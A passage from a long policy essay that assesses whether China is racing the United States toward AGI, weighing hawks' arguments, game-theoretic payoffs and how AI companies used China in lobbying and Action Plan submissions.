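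Readers of the plan disagree about its tone. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued", considering that Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 highest-scoring language models. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* describes Beijing's embrace of AI as "all-in". The economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. I think both readings are right, because Beijing is all-in on AI for factories, hospitals and offices but subdued about AGI. It is also serious about military AI. Janes reports that the plan gives priority to what the People's Liberation Army calls "intelligentised" warfare, which gives American generals reason to worry whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in superintelligence.

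If China's leadership had secretly decided to build AGI first, it might well have written this sort of half-sentence in its public plan. But Beijing uses five-year plans to tell provinces, banks and companies what to do, and it would be hard to run a national crash program while telling them all to work on something else.

### Money and chips

Comparisons of spending support the same conclusion, though less firmly than critics suggest. Transformer notes that Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That is only one pair of companies, and the comparison would look less lopsided with Alibaba and its $53 billion. The state-controlled Bank of China has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics. Even if it paid out the whole sum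 in one year, that would be less than a quarter of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

China could badly want AGI and still spend little on it, because its companies have less capital than American ones and cannot freely buy the best chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese labs in this position to bet everything on scale. This explains their strategy, but not what they would do with more chips.

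The state's use of the chips China has is more informative. A serious state-led attempt at AGI would have to gather chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. The five-year plan spreads them around instead. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant writing in the DigiChina forum, describes a national network meant to send work to underused data centers, along with new limits on local officials who had been building data centers without checking whether they were needed. The plan also aims to make computing cheaper for small companies. When Moonshot ran short of chips in July 2026, a government racing to AGI would presumably have found it some.

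### The companies that do want AGI

The hawks' best evidence is what Chinese executives have said. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. The heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have stated similar ambitions, and Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. Even Dan Wang, who has doubts about a decisive advantage, describes the Chinese labs as "doggedly in pursuit" of the American ones in an extract published by the Lowy Institute.

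Some of these people mean something different by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Anyone who believes this will invest in robots, which Beijing already wants for its factories.

In October 2025 NBC News ran a report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", and added that some Americans were taking notice. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a counterpoint to their own view that China does not seem to be racing. If the talk was only starting in late 2025, it is poor support for Helberg's claim that China was already racing in 2024. The report also came less than three months after the American Action Plan, about when one would expect such talk if American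 talk were having an effect. But Chinese researchers may simply have noticed that the models were getting much better.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count the contest among American companies as a race to AGI. By the same standard, China is in the race if its companies are trying to build AGI, even with less money and worse chips. If a country is racing only when its government organizes the effort, the American record is also mixed. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a government racing to AGI. Helberg's claim is defensible if "China" means several Chinese companies. But a national security commission would need it to mean the Chinese government, and the public evidence is against that version of the claim.

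The Chinese state could turn the first kind of race into the second, since it has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. So far it has used that power for other purposes. Charles Sun, a researcher at Yale, writes in the DigiChina forum that the state is using subsidies and contracts to make its preferences profitable, rather than telling companies which models to build. The USCC, which raised the alarm in 2024, has since reported something similar. Its *China Bulletin* (2026) says that Chinese leaders have pressed labs to use domestic hardware but have not yet applied the same pressure to how the labs train their models, even where Americans accuse them of distillation.

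### Words, chip controls and DeepSeek

If Beijing was not racing in 2024, American talk of a race may have begun to change that. The effect of the talk is hard to separate from the effects of the chip controls and of DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but each should influence Chinese leaders differently. If they came to believe what Americans say about AGI, they would concentrate computing power in one project, impose secrecy on the labs and make AGI a goal. Chip controls would lead them to make their own chips and waste fewer of the ones they had. DeepSeek's success would make them more confident and more eager to put Chinese models to use.

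The clearest change by far is in chip policy. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society, notes that Beijing drafted its 2021 plan before the American controls and treated chips as part of ordinary industrial upgrading. In the new plan, Beijing promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other key technologies. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Some data centers that use Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before Beijing had finished the plan, because large public contracts are hard to win otherwise.

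One would expect all this from a country that has lost its chip supplier, whatever the supplier said at the time. Race talk may still be partly to blame, since Transformer traces the controls partly to American fears about AGI. But the controls set off a drive for independence in chips, not a race to AGI, though that independence would make such a race easier later.

The two five-year plans also offer a rough test of whether American talk changed Chinese policy. Americans had been warning about a Chinese lead in AI since 2017, but Beijing's 2021 plan mentioned AI only six times. The later plan mentioned it 52 times, and came after the chip controls, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. So several years of talk without controls had little visible effect. The test is only rough because the talk changed too. Before ChatGPT, few American politicians said that AGI would settle the balance of power.

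DeepSeek's success explains some of what the controls do not. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the government redoubled its push for AI adoption after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western ones. This cannot be the full explanation, because Beijing first announced the AI+ Initiative in 2024 and DeepSeek's V3 appeared only at the end of that year, but it does fit a change in mood. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years ago Chinese science officials worried mainly about being too far behind the United States. Many researchers now see the plan as a sign of confidence. If officials had believed American warnings about permanent subjection, they would sound more frightened.

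China's travel warnings to its AI leaders may have had simpler causes than American talk of a race. Reuters reported in 2025 that the authorities had told these leaders to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that Americans would press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. Such secrecy would be expected in an arms race, but Beijing already had reason to fear detentions because Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. And after DeepSeek's success, its engineers knew things that foreigners might want to learn. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Chinese labs were still giving away the weights of some of their best models in late 2026.

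China's official language has hardened. Chorzempa finds phrases in the five-year plan about "fierce international competition" and storming "heavily fortified positions", and sees striking similarities to Trump's Action Plan. But Chinese officials have used military metaphors for many campaigns, including the one against rural poverty, so the metaphors alone are weak evidence that China is racing. The talk of competition is stronger evidence, though it may be a response to more than three years of chip controls rather than to American speeches.

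Meanwhile, Chinese officials were talking more about safety, which is not what one would expect if race talk were pushing them to race. A resolution that Xi Jinping helped to draft in 2024 proposed an "AI security oversight system". In February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Beijing again stressed "orderly" development in the draft of the new plan (The Star, *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, 2026). Lovely warns that leaders like to exaggerate how cooperative they are, and these commitments are easy to make. But it would be odd for a government to add them just as it was deciding to put winning above everything else.

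### A remark in Shanghai

The most direct evidence that American words mattered is an account from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings complained that the plan's first line, which refers to a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

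The remark comes from one unnamed person, and a Chinese delegate might say it to an American for diplomatic reasons. At the same conference Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance, so the people arguing for guardrails had evidently not lost. But the remark is plausible, and it suggests that race talk could do harm even if Chinese leaders don't believe in AGI. In an assurance game, it may be enough for the talk to weaken the people in Beijing who say that the Americans can be trusted to hold back.

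Much of the other damage that critics attribute to the narrative came from policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo similarly blames the competition, including American efforts to slow Chinese developers, for holding up an international safety framework.

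The half-sentence on AGI in the five-year plan might also be an effect of American talk. Beijing adopted the plan sixteen months after the commission called for a Manhattan Project, and no major national policy had mentioned AGI before. Chinese planners may have included AGI because Americans took it so seriously. Or they may have included it because DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had all said by then that they wanted to build it, and a plan for Chinese AI until 2030 would have looked strange if it ignored the goal of the country's best labs. Outsiders don't know which reason, if either, influenced the drafters.

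In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was racing to superintelligence. Earlier that year the two governments had been considering official talks on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. So there was little sign by then that the prophecy had fulfilled itself. It may be too early to tell, since the Soviet missile buildup took about a decade and only two years have passed since the commission's report. If Beijing does change its mind, the first sign will probably be a decision to build those very large computing clusters and give most of their chips to one or two labs, rather than a speech.

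## The hawks' reply that the competition exists regardless

A hawk can accept that Beijing shows few signs of racing and still think the United States has to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took roughly this position in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote about what would follow "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he evidently thought the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had not yet done so. He also admitted that he did not know its intentions. He predicted that China would compete for superintelligence once it understood what superintelligence could do, whatever Americans said in the meantime. Evidence that China was not racing in 2024 therefore doesn't refute his argument, though it does refute Helberg's claim that China was racing.

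### Rivalry without speeches

The hawks' oldest argument is about rivalry between states in general, not AI in particular. No authority stands above states to protect them from one another, so each has to rely on its own strength, and a state that grows quickly frightens the one that was ahead. Thucydides explained the war between Athens and Sparta this way. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, puts AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. The Week's *How America's obsession with global democracy has led us astray*, a general foreign policy commentary, likewise attributes the tension with China more to power and clashing interests than to China's form of government.

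China's aims also predate talk of an AI race. Beijing claimed Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, decades before anyone trained a language model. Even the American fear of losing an AI race began partly as a response to China's 2017 AI plan.

All this is good evidence that the rivalry would exist without the race narrative. But rivals still choose what to compete over. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies even as they agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Washington also shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, as Rendall and colleagues point out. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to a Chinese superintelligence that escapes Chinese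 control.

If states care most about survival, a machine that nobody controls threatens them too. The theory therefore predicts competition over chips, drones and hacking, but a race to superintelligence only if leaders expect to control what they build. Their expectations depend partly on what other people tell them, so talk could still affect whether they race.

### What wakes Beijing

Hawks also argue that Chinese leaders pay attention to what Americans build and ban, not to what they say. Aschenbrenner expected both Beijing and Washington to take AI more seriously in response to yearly leaps in capability, AI that does the work of software engineers, companies worth $10 trillion and computing clusters that cost $1 trillion. Chinese policy gives this view some support, since its clearest changes followed the chip controls.

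In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach compared the essay's dated forecasts with what had happened since and found its account of computing and energy more convincing than its account of politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, but Washington loosened its chip controls and let commercial deals go ahead, even though it could see the growth in computing up close. This suggests that someone has to persuade leaders of what that growth means, which gives talk a larger role than the hawks' argument allows.

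The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and calls his story "performative", meaning that it helps create the dangerous world it describes. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate the 20th century's existential threats because they treated them as threats to the nation rather than to humanity.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that beliefs about AI can be self-fulfilling. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. That belief could be self-fulfilling too, since governments that hold it have little reason to negotiate. Amodei may still be right that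 China would keep going, but he would need evidence about China to show it.

Even if the hawks are right that only actions drive the competition, they recommend many of those actions, so their argument is a decent defense of talking about a race but not of racing. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses make each other harsher, until a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that racing may convince a rival that it has to race.

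### The price of losing

Aschenbrenner's next argument works even if China is unlikely to race. To show what losing might mean, he uses the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

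He also thinks an authoritarian winner might never lose power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt, but robots could be perfectly obedient. Amodei has the same fear, and adds that a balance of power between countries would not help the people trapped inside an autocracy. Outside the companies, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls on the "Free World" to win the AGI race and to avert the existential risks that the winner would still face.

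Whether a 10 percent chance of a loss that bad is reason enough to race depends on how racing changes that chance. Suppose that if the United States holds back, there is a 10 percent chance that China races, in which case it certainly wins. Suppose also that if both countries race, China wins a quarter of the time. If China's decision doesn't depend on what the United States does, American racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. But if American racing makes China 60 percent likely to race, the chance of a Chinese victory rises to 15 percent.

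With these numbers, racing backfires if it makes a Chinese race more than four times as likely. It can't backfire in this way if the chance that China races against a restrained America is already above 25 percent, because the United States would be better off competing even if that made a Chinese race certain. The argument from high stakes therefore needs separate evidence that China is fairly likely to race anyway.

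The calculation also leaves out accidents and war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- misaligned AGI takes power;
- someone uses obedient AGI to take power;
- a rival starts a war to prevent either of these;
- a series of disruptions breaks down society;
- people gradually hand over control to machines that follow instructions.

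Solving the technical alignment problem would directly remove only the first of these risks. A hawk who wants to insure against a small chance of Chinese domination should want to insure against these risks too, and human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

An American victory wouldn't rule out tyranny either, since, as Rendall and colleagues note, a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Current Affairs is a bit unfair in accusing Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, because his list of those who might use AI to seize power puts democracies second, after the CCP, and AI companies fourth. He wants strict limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda, but he also wants to arm democracies with AI now, before some of the laws that would restrain them exist.

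If the chance of a race is modest, the United States has better reason to prepare for one than to start one. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand was that AI labs protect their secrets from spies, which the country could do without building AI any faster. It could also watch for very large computing clusters in China and plan what to do if they appeared. These measures would give Beijing much less reason to respond than a crash program would.

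### Spending a lead

Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of a race is a reason to be far ahead in it. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, and thinks developers may need to stop for six months during it to make sure they can control what they have built. A country with a two-year lead could stop for that long and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety".

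He calls the alternative, a treaty, "fanciful." In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret program to build a few more would not have changed much. But if a few months' lead in AI decides everything, a country that cheats on a treaty could win outright.

Amodei similarly proposes denying China chips and chipmaking tools for a few years, to give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Part of this argument is clearly right. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a team that knows it is far ahead takes more care than one that knows it is barely ahead.

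But the United States does not seem to have such a lead. The 93-day gap Raschka measured in December 2026 is much closer to two months than to two years. American companies may have a larger lead with models they have not released, and Amodei thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to keep. Catching up costs less than advancing, partly because the follower can train on the leader's outputs. The follower can also steal the model. They report that observers generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level keeps out a determined and well-funded state. If all else failed, the follower could sabotage or bomb a data center.

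They also question how large a lead would have to be. Perhaps an AI at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the winner needs to be far ahead, not just first.

Racing can also reduce the total time available for safety research, even if it gives the United States a lead. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away if nobody races, and racing cuts this to six years but gives the United States a two-year lead. If the country spends the whole lead on safety, superintelligence arrives after eight years, so safety researchers have two years fewer than they would have had without a race.

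Hawks can answer that those last two years would be worth more than earlier ones, because researchers could study the dangerous systems directly, with help from AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this is a real argument for speed but reply that racing also shortens the useful period. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. The two sides then disagree about how much a year of research near the end is worth compared with a year now, and neither has a good estimate.

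Developers also have to be able to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their systems stay below the level they know how to handle. Tests can show when they are about to cross that level, but this is of little use if they can't stop. A company's lead can also be shorter than its country's. If an American company is a year ahead of China but a month ahead of its nearest American competitor, it can delay for only a month before that competitor catches up, unless the two slow down together.

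Amodei therefore wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. He acknowledges that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic has proposed, and blames the trillions of dollars a year at stake. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would use a lead to work on safety either, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

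In a comment that Obsolete reprinted in full, the essayist Gwern asked what the United States would do if it won the race to AGI by a year. In Gwern's scenario, Xi Jinping realizes his mistake and orders a crash program. The United States could try to cripple that program by hacking, seek the United Nations' approval for air strikes on China, license the technology to Beijing to buy it off, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern rejected the idea of asking the AGIs for a better plan, because a workable plan might well be one that Americans had already refused to carry out.

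Gwern compared this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders should have asked the same question when they learned that Germany had no serious rival program. Building the bomb made other countries want one.

The question is hardest for people who expect AI to improve gradually, because a year's lead would then bring prosperity but no lasting control. Aschenbrenner can say that a year is plenty, since he thinks a lead of months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. He also has a plan for using the lead.

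### Winning first and bargaining later

Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed something similar in October 2024 and called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger opponent.

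The idea of building strength first and negotiating later is also common outside AI. Persuasion's *Why America Need Not Turn Every Country Into A Democracy* recommends it for dealing with Beijing and Moscow. It answers the objection that this would provoke an arms race by arguing that both rivals have limited resources, and that the first Cold War never became an all-out war even though the West spent far more on defense than it does now. That is a fair answer for ordinary weapons, because a country slowly falling behind in tanks can wait for its luck to change. But a country that expects permanent defeat within months, as one might in an AI race, has a reason to act at once.

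Aschenbrenner sees this danger. He writes that the incentives for a first strike will initially be "tremendous", and hopes that offering China a deal will keep it from trying sabotage as a last resort. But he would make the offer only when victory was clear, and the danger begins before that. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not go to war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and would then either accept American terms or be weak enough for the United States to disarm it with acceptable losses.

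China would also have to believe the promise. A country with overwhelming superiority could break its word at any time, and the hawks don't agree on what the promise would be. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference. Amodei, in his 2024 essay, hoped that democracies would use better AI to get uncensored information into autocracies and gradually move them towards democracy. In 2026 he supported using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raised the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. The commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* would also require democratic reforms. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that the terms would get worse after China gave up competing. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China",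 and argues that it is against America's security interests.

Aschenbrenner says that leading first and bargaining afterwards worked with nuclear weapons, but the offer the United States made while it had a monopoly on the bomb failed. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal, and the two superpowers promoted it together.

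The critics' alternative has problems too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want international agreements with verification, so that each country can check whether the other is complying, and enforcement to penalize cheating. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They also consider a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they also think that a mistaken attack on a data center could lead to nuclear war and that better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without large data centers.

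Their payoffs show how much their argument depends on cooperation. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and then lower the payoffs for racing, because of its risks and because a lead may not be decisive. They end with 3 to each side if neither races, 1 to each if both do, and 3 to the racer and 0 to the other if only one does. With these numbers, a government certain that its rival won't race gains nothing by racing, but one with even a slight doubt still does better to race. If the benefits of cooperation raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a government would do better not to race if it was more than 50 percent sure that its rival wouldn't. The case against racing is therefore also a case for building that cooperation, and it is much weaker if Amodei is right to doubt most kinds of international cooperation on AI. He makes an exception for bioweapons, because dictators don't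 want terrorists to have them either.

### The argument from motive

Many people who argue for racing stand to profit from it. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would benefit Meta, the company he runs.

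Hawks reply that none of this makes the claim false, and they are right. A speaker's profit motive can at worst make the testimony worthless; it is not evidence against the claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China will race, and then hears an executive say that it will. If the executive would have said so whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 30 percent. If the executive is twice as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, the listener should move up to about 46 percent.

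A speaker's motive matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can test a released Chinese model, so it makes little difference who says it is good. An executive who says an unreleased American model will soon transform warfare is asking people to take the claim on trust. Rendall and colleagues think, however, that some people who promote the race narrative probably believe it.

Investments can also follow from beliefs. Aschenbrenner published his essay before he started the fund, and someone who expected AI to transform the world would want to invest in it. This is evidence that he believes what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he is right. A fund that bets on AI could also do well even if China never raced.

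The argument from motive is even weaker against hawks outside the companies, such as Allison and Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden. If their reasons are good, the case for competition doesn't depend on Anthropic or Meta. Executives' motives help explain why policymakers in Washington heard this case so often, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it is true.

### What would change their minds

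Both sides can fit almost anything China does into their argument. If China doesn't race, a hawk can say it hasn't yet recognized AI's importance, and if it does, a critic can say the Americans provoked it. To avoid this, each side would have to say in advance what evidence would count against its view.

A hawk who thinks that China will race once it understands AI should become less confident if American models make another large leap and China has enough chips for a project of its own, but Beijing still spreads them among factories and hospitals. Chinese consent to foreign inspections of its largest data centers would be stronger evidence against the hawk's view. Critics should change their minds if documents showed that Chinese leaders had chosen to pursue superintelligence before Americans began to talk about a race to it, or if the United States visibly slowed down and China sped up.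 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, so evidence of such a rival would remove much of their case.

Recent American policy offers a rough test of whether Chinese leaders respond more to words or to deeds. In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although his administration had loosened the controls on chip sales to China. If Chinese leaders respond mainly to deeds, they should feel less pressure to make their own chips. If they respond mainly to words, they should become more interested in AGI even as chips get easier to buy. Progress in AI could also increase their interest, so knowing what reasons they gave one another would help identify the cause.

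The argument for a lead would look stronger if the gap grew to a year or more, the labs could keep out foreign spies, and the leading developers used some of their lead to slow down. If they had a comfortable lead and didn't use any of it to slow down, the argument would look weaker.

Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. If AI improves too gradually for that, a country gains little by cheating, so a treaty is more practical, and there is also less to gain from racing. If such a lead would be decisive, a treaty is much harder to keep, but the country that is behind also has its strongest reason to attack before the leader finishes.

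## Who promoted the race narrative and what they asked for

Most of the evidence for the second charge, that the race narrative serves the companies that repeat it, is in English, and much of it is in public records in Washington. A single document can show that a company asked for something and cited China as the reason, but it takes more evidence to show that this argument got the company what it wanted, because officials might have agreed anyway.

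*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues, is the main attempt to document who promoted the race narrative and what they asked for. Lu's summary of it for Transformer draws on testimony, advertisements, company submissions, contracts, officials' careers and interviews with China specialists. Such evidence can show that many companies used the race argument for many purposes, but not how often it worked, because collecting cases of companies citing China misses those that got the same things without mentioning it.

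The AI Now Institute has put similar material on a timeline. This helps rule out causes, since a speech in 2023 can't have won a contract signed in 2022, but events in the right order may still be unrelated.

In *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion essay in Responsible Statecraft, the journalist Shakeel Hashim writes that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote the paper, so the essay and the paper are not fully independent. The lobbyists' habit also shows only that they think it works. The essay also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has said that policymakers shift from talking about regulation to talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China. His account is closer to evidence of an effect, though he is describing his own success.

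Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that there is an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Companies may also have found an audience that already believed in the race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and traces the framing largely to officials and commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. Critics in that literature add that the narrative promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defense contractors, which could be true whoever started it.

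### From Altman's pitch to Scale's advertisement

According to a New Yorker investigation retold in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Sam Altman began warning American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to match it. When the officials asked for his source, he said, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program.

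In this case, someone checked the claim about China when the speaker made it, and he could not support it. But the account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to a magazine about nine years later, and he may have said "I've heard things" because he had heard a rumor and believed it. The pitch failed, and OpenAI's first very large investment, $1 billion in 2019, came from Microsoft.

Mark Zuckerberg brought up China in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind them. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

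Congress passed no law restricting facial recognition, but Zuckerberg's warning may have made no difference, since Congress has passed few laws on consumer technology. Facebook shut down its own facial recognition system in 2021, citing public concern, so by then the company evidently didn't think it needed the feature to keep up with China.

The argument had more visible results when an official body made it. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission predicted that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". It asked for more research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls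 on chipmaking equipment.

The Pentagon's budget request for AI slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, so the commission got less than half of what it wanted. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the broad chip controls of October 2022 to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission.

This is the best case of the race narrative leading to a major policy, but it doesn't fit the second charge well. The controls cost American chipmakers sales in one of their largest markets. Responsible Statecraft notes that Schmidt created White Stork in August 2023 to develop attack drones, but these were for Ukraine to use against Russia, and Ukraine would want them whether or not China was racing.

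Military contractors had a more direct interest. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022.

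Wang testified in July 2023, so his testimony didn't win Scale the 2022 deal, though it may have helped with later ones. The Pentagon had also been making the same argument for years. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned of China's ambitions. By repeating that warning, Wang may have been flattering the Pentagon more than persuading it.

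In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Scale bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell him that "America must win the AI war." It directed readers to a five-point plan that included more federal investment in AI. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Wang made his recommendations because the new White House planned to support technology aggressively and was inviting the industry's advice. That explains the timing of his request, and it has little to do with anything China had just done.

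In the letter behind the advertisement, Wang asked for more than deregulation. He wanted agency heads to work out where existing rules apply to AI "and where they may require new ones". He also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop ways of testing AI systems. Scale sells testing as well as data, so the testing request also suited its business.

### Two submissions on the same day

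In February 2025 the White House invited comments on what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI and Google both answered on March 13 and asked for many of the same things. OpenAI relied heavily on China to justify its requests, while Google hardly mentioned China.

In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) describes a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He argues that American state laws and copyright rules give China an advantage, because American companies have to obey them and Chinese ones mostly won't. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China and says the submission uses China to justify every policy proposal. That is true of the five headline proposals, but many of the detailed requests don't rely on China. For example, Lehane wants college savings accounts to cover training for electricians, and he wants the government to approve AI software faster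 because approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with a commercial standard of one to three.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) refers to a "global AI competition" and says the American lead "is not assured". But it names China only in a passage about patents, which warns that foreign holders of bad patents could use them to obstruct American companies.

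The table compares the main requests with what the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contained when it came out that July.

| Request | OpenAI's argument about China | Google's argument | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | China benefits when American companies have to comply with burdensome state laws | A patchwork of state laws would slow development | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money |
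| Protect training on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | AI needs to learn from public knowledge, and negotiating with owners is slow | Nothing |
| Faster approval of data centers and power lines | Investment will otherwise flow to projects that Beijing backs | Power supply is the main constraint on growth | New exemptions from environmental review, and federal land |
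| Public financing | The same | Government tools should reduce the risk of investing in new kinds of power generation | No loans, guarantees or tax credits for data centers |
| More AI in government | China has ambitious adoption targets | Agencies could work better and buy more cheaply | AI models for every federal employee whose work could benefit |

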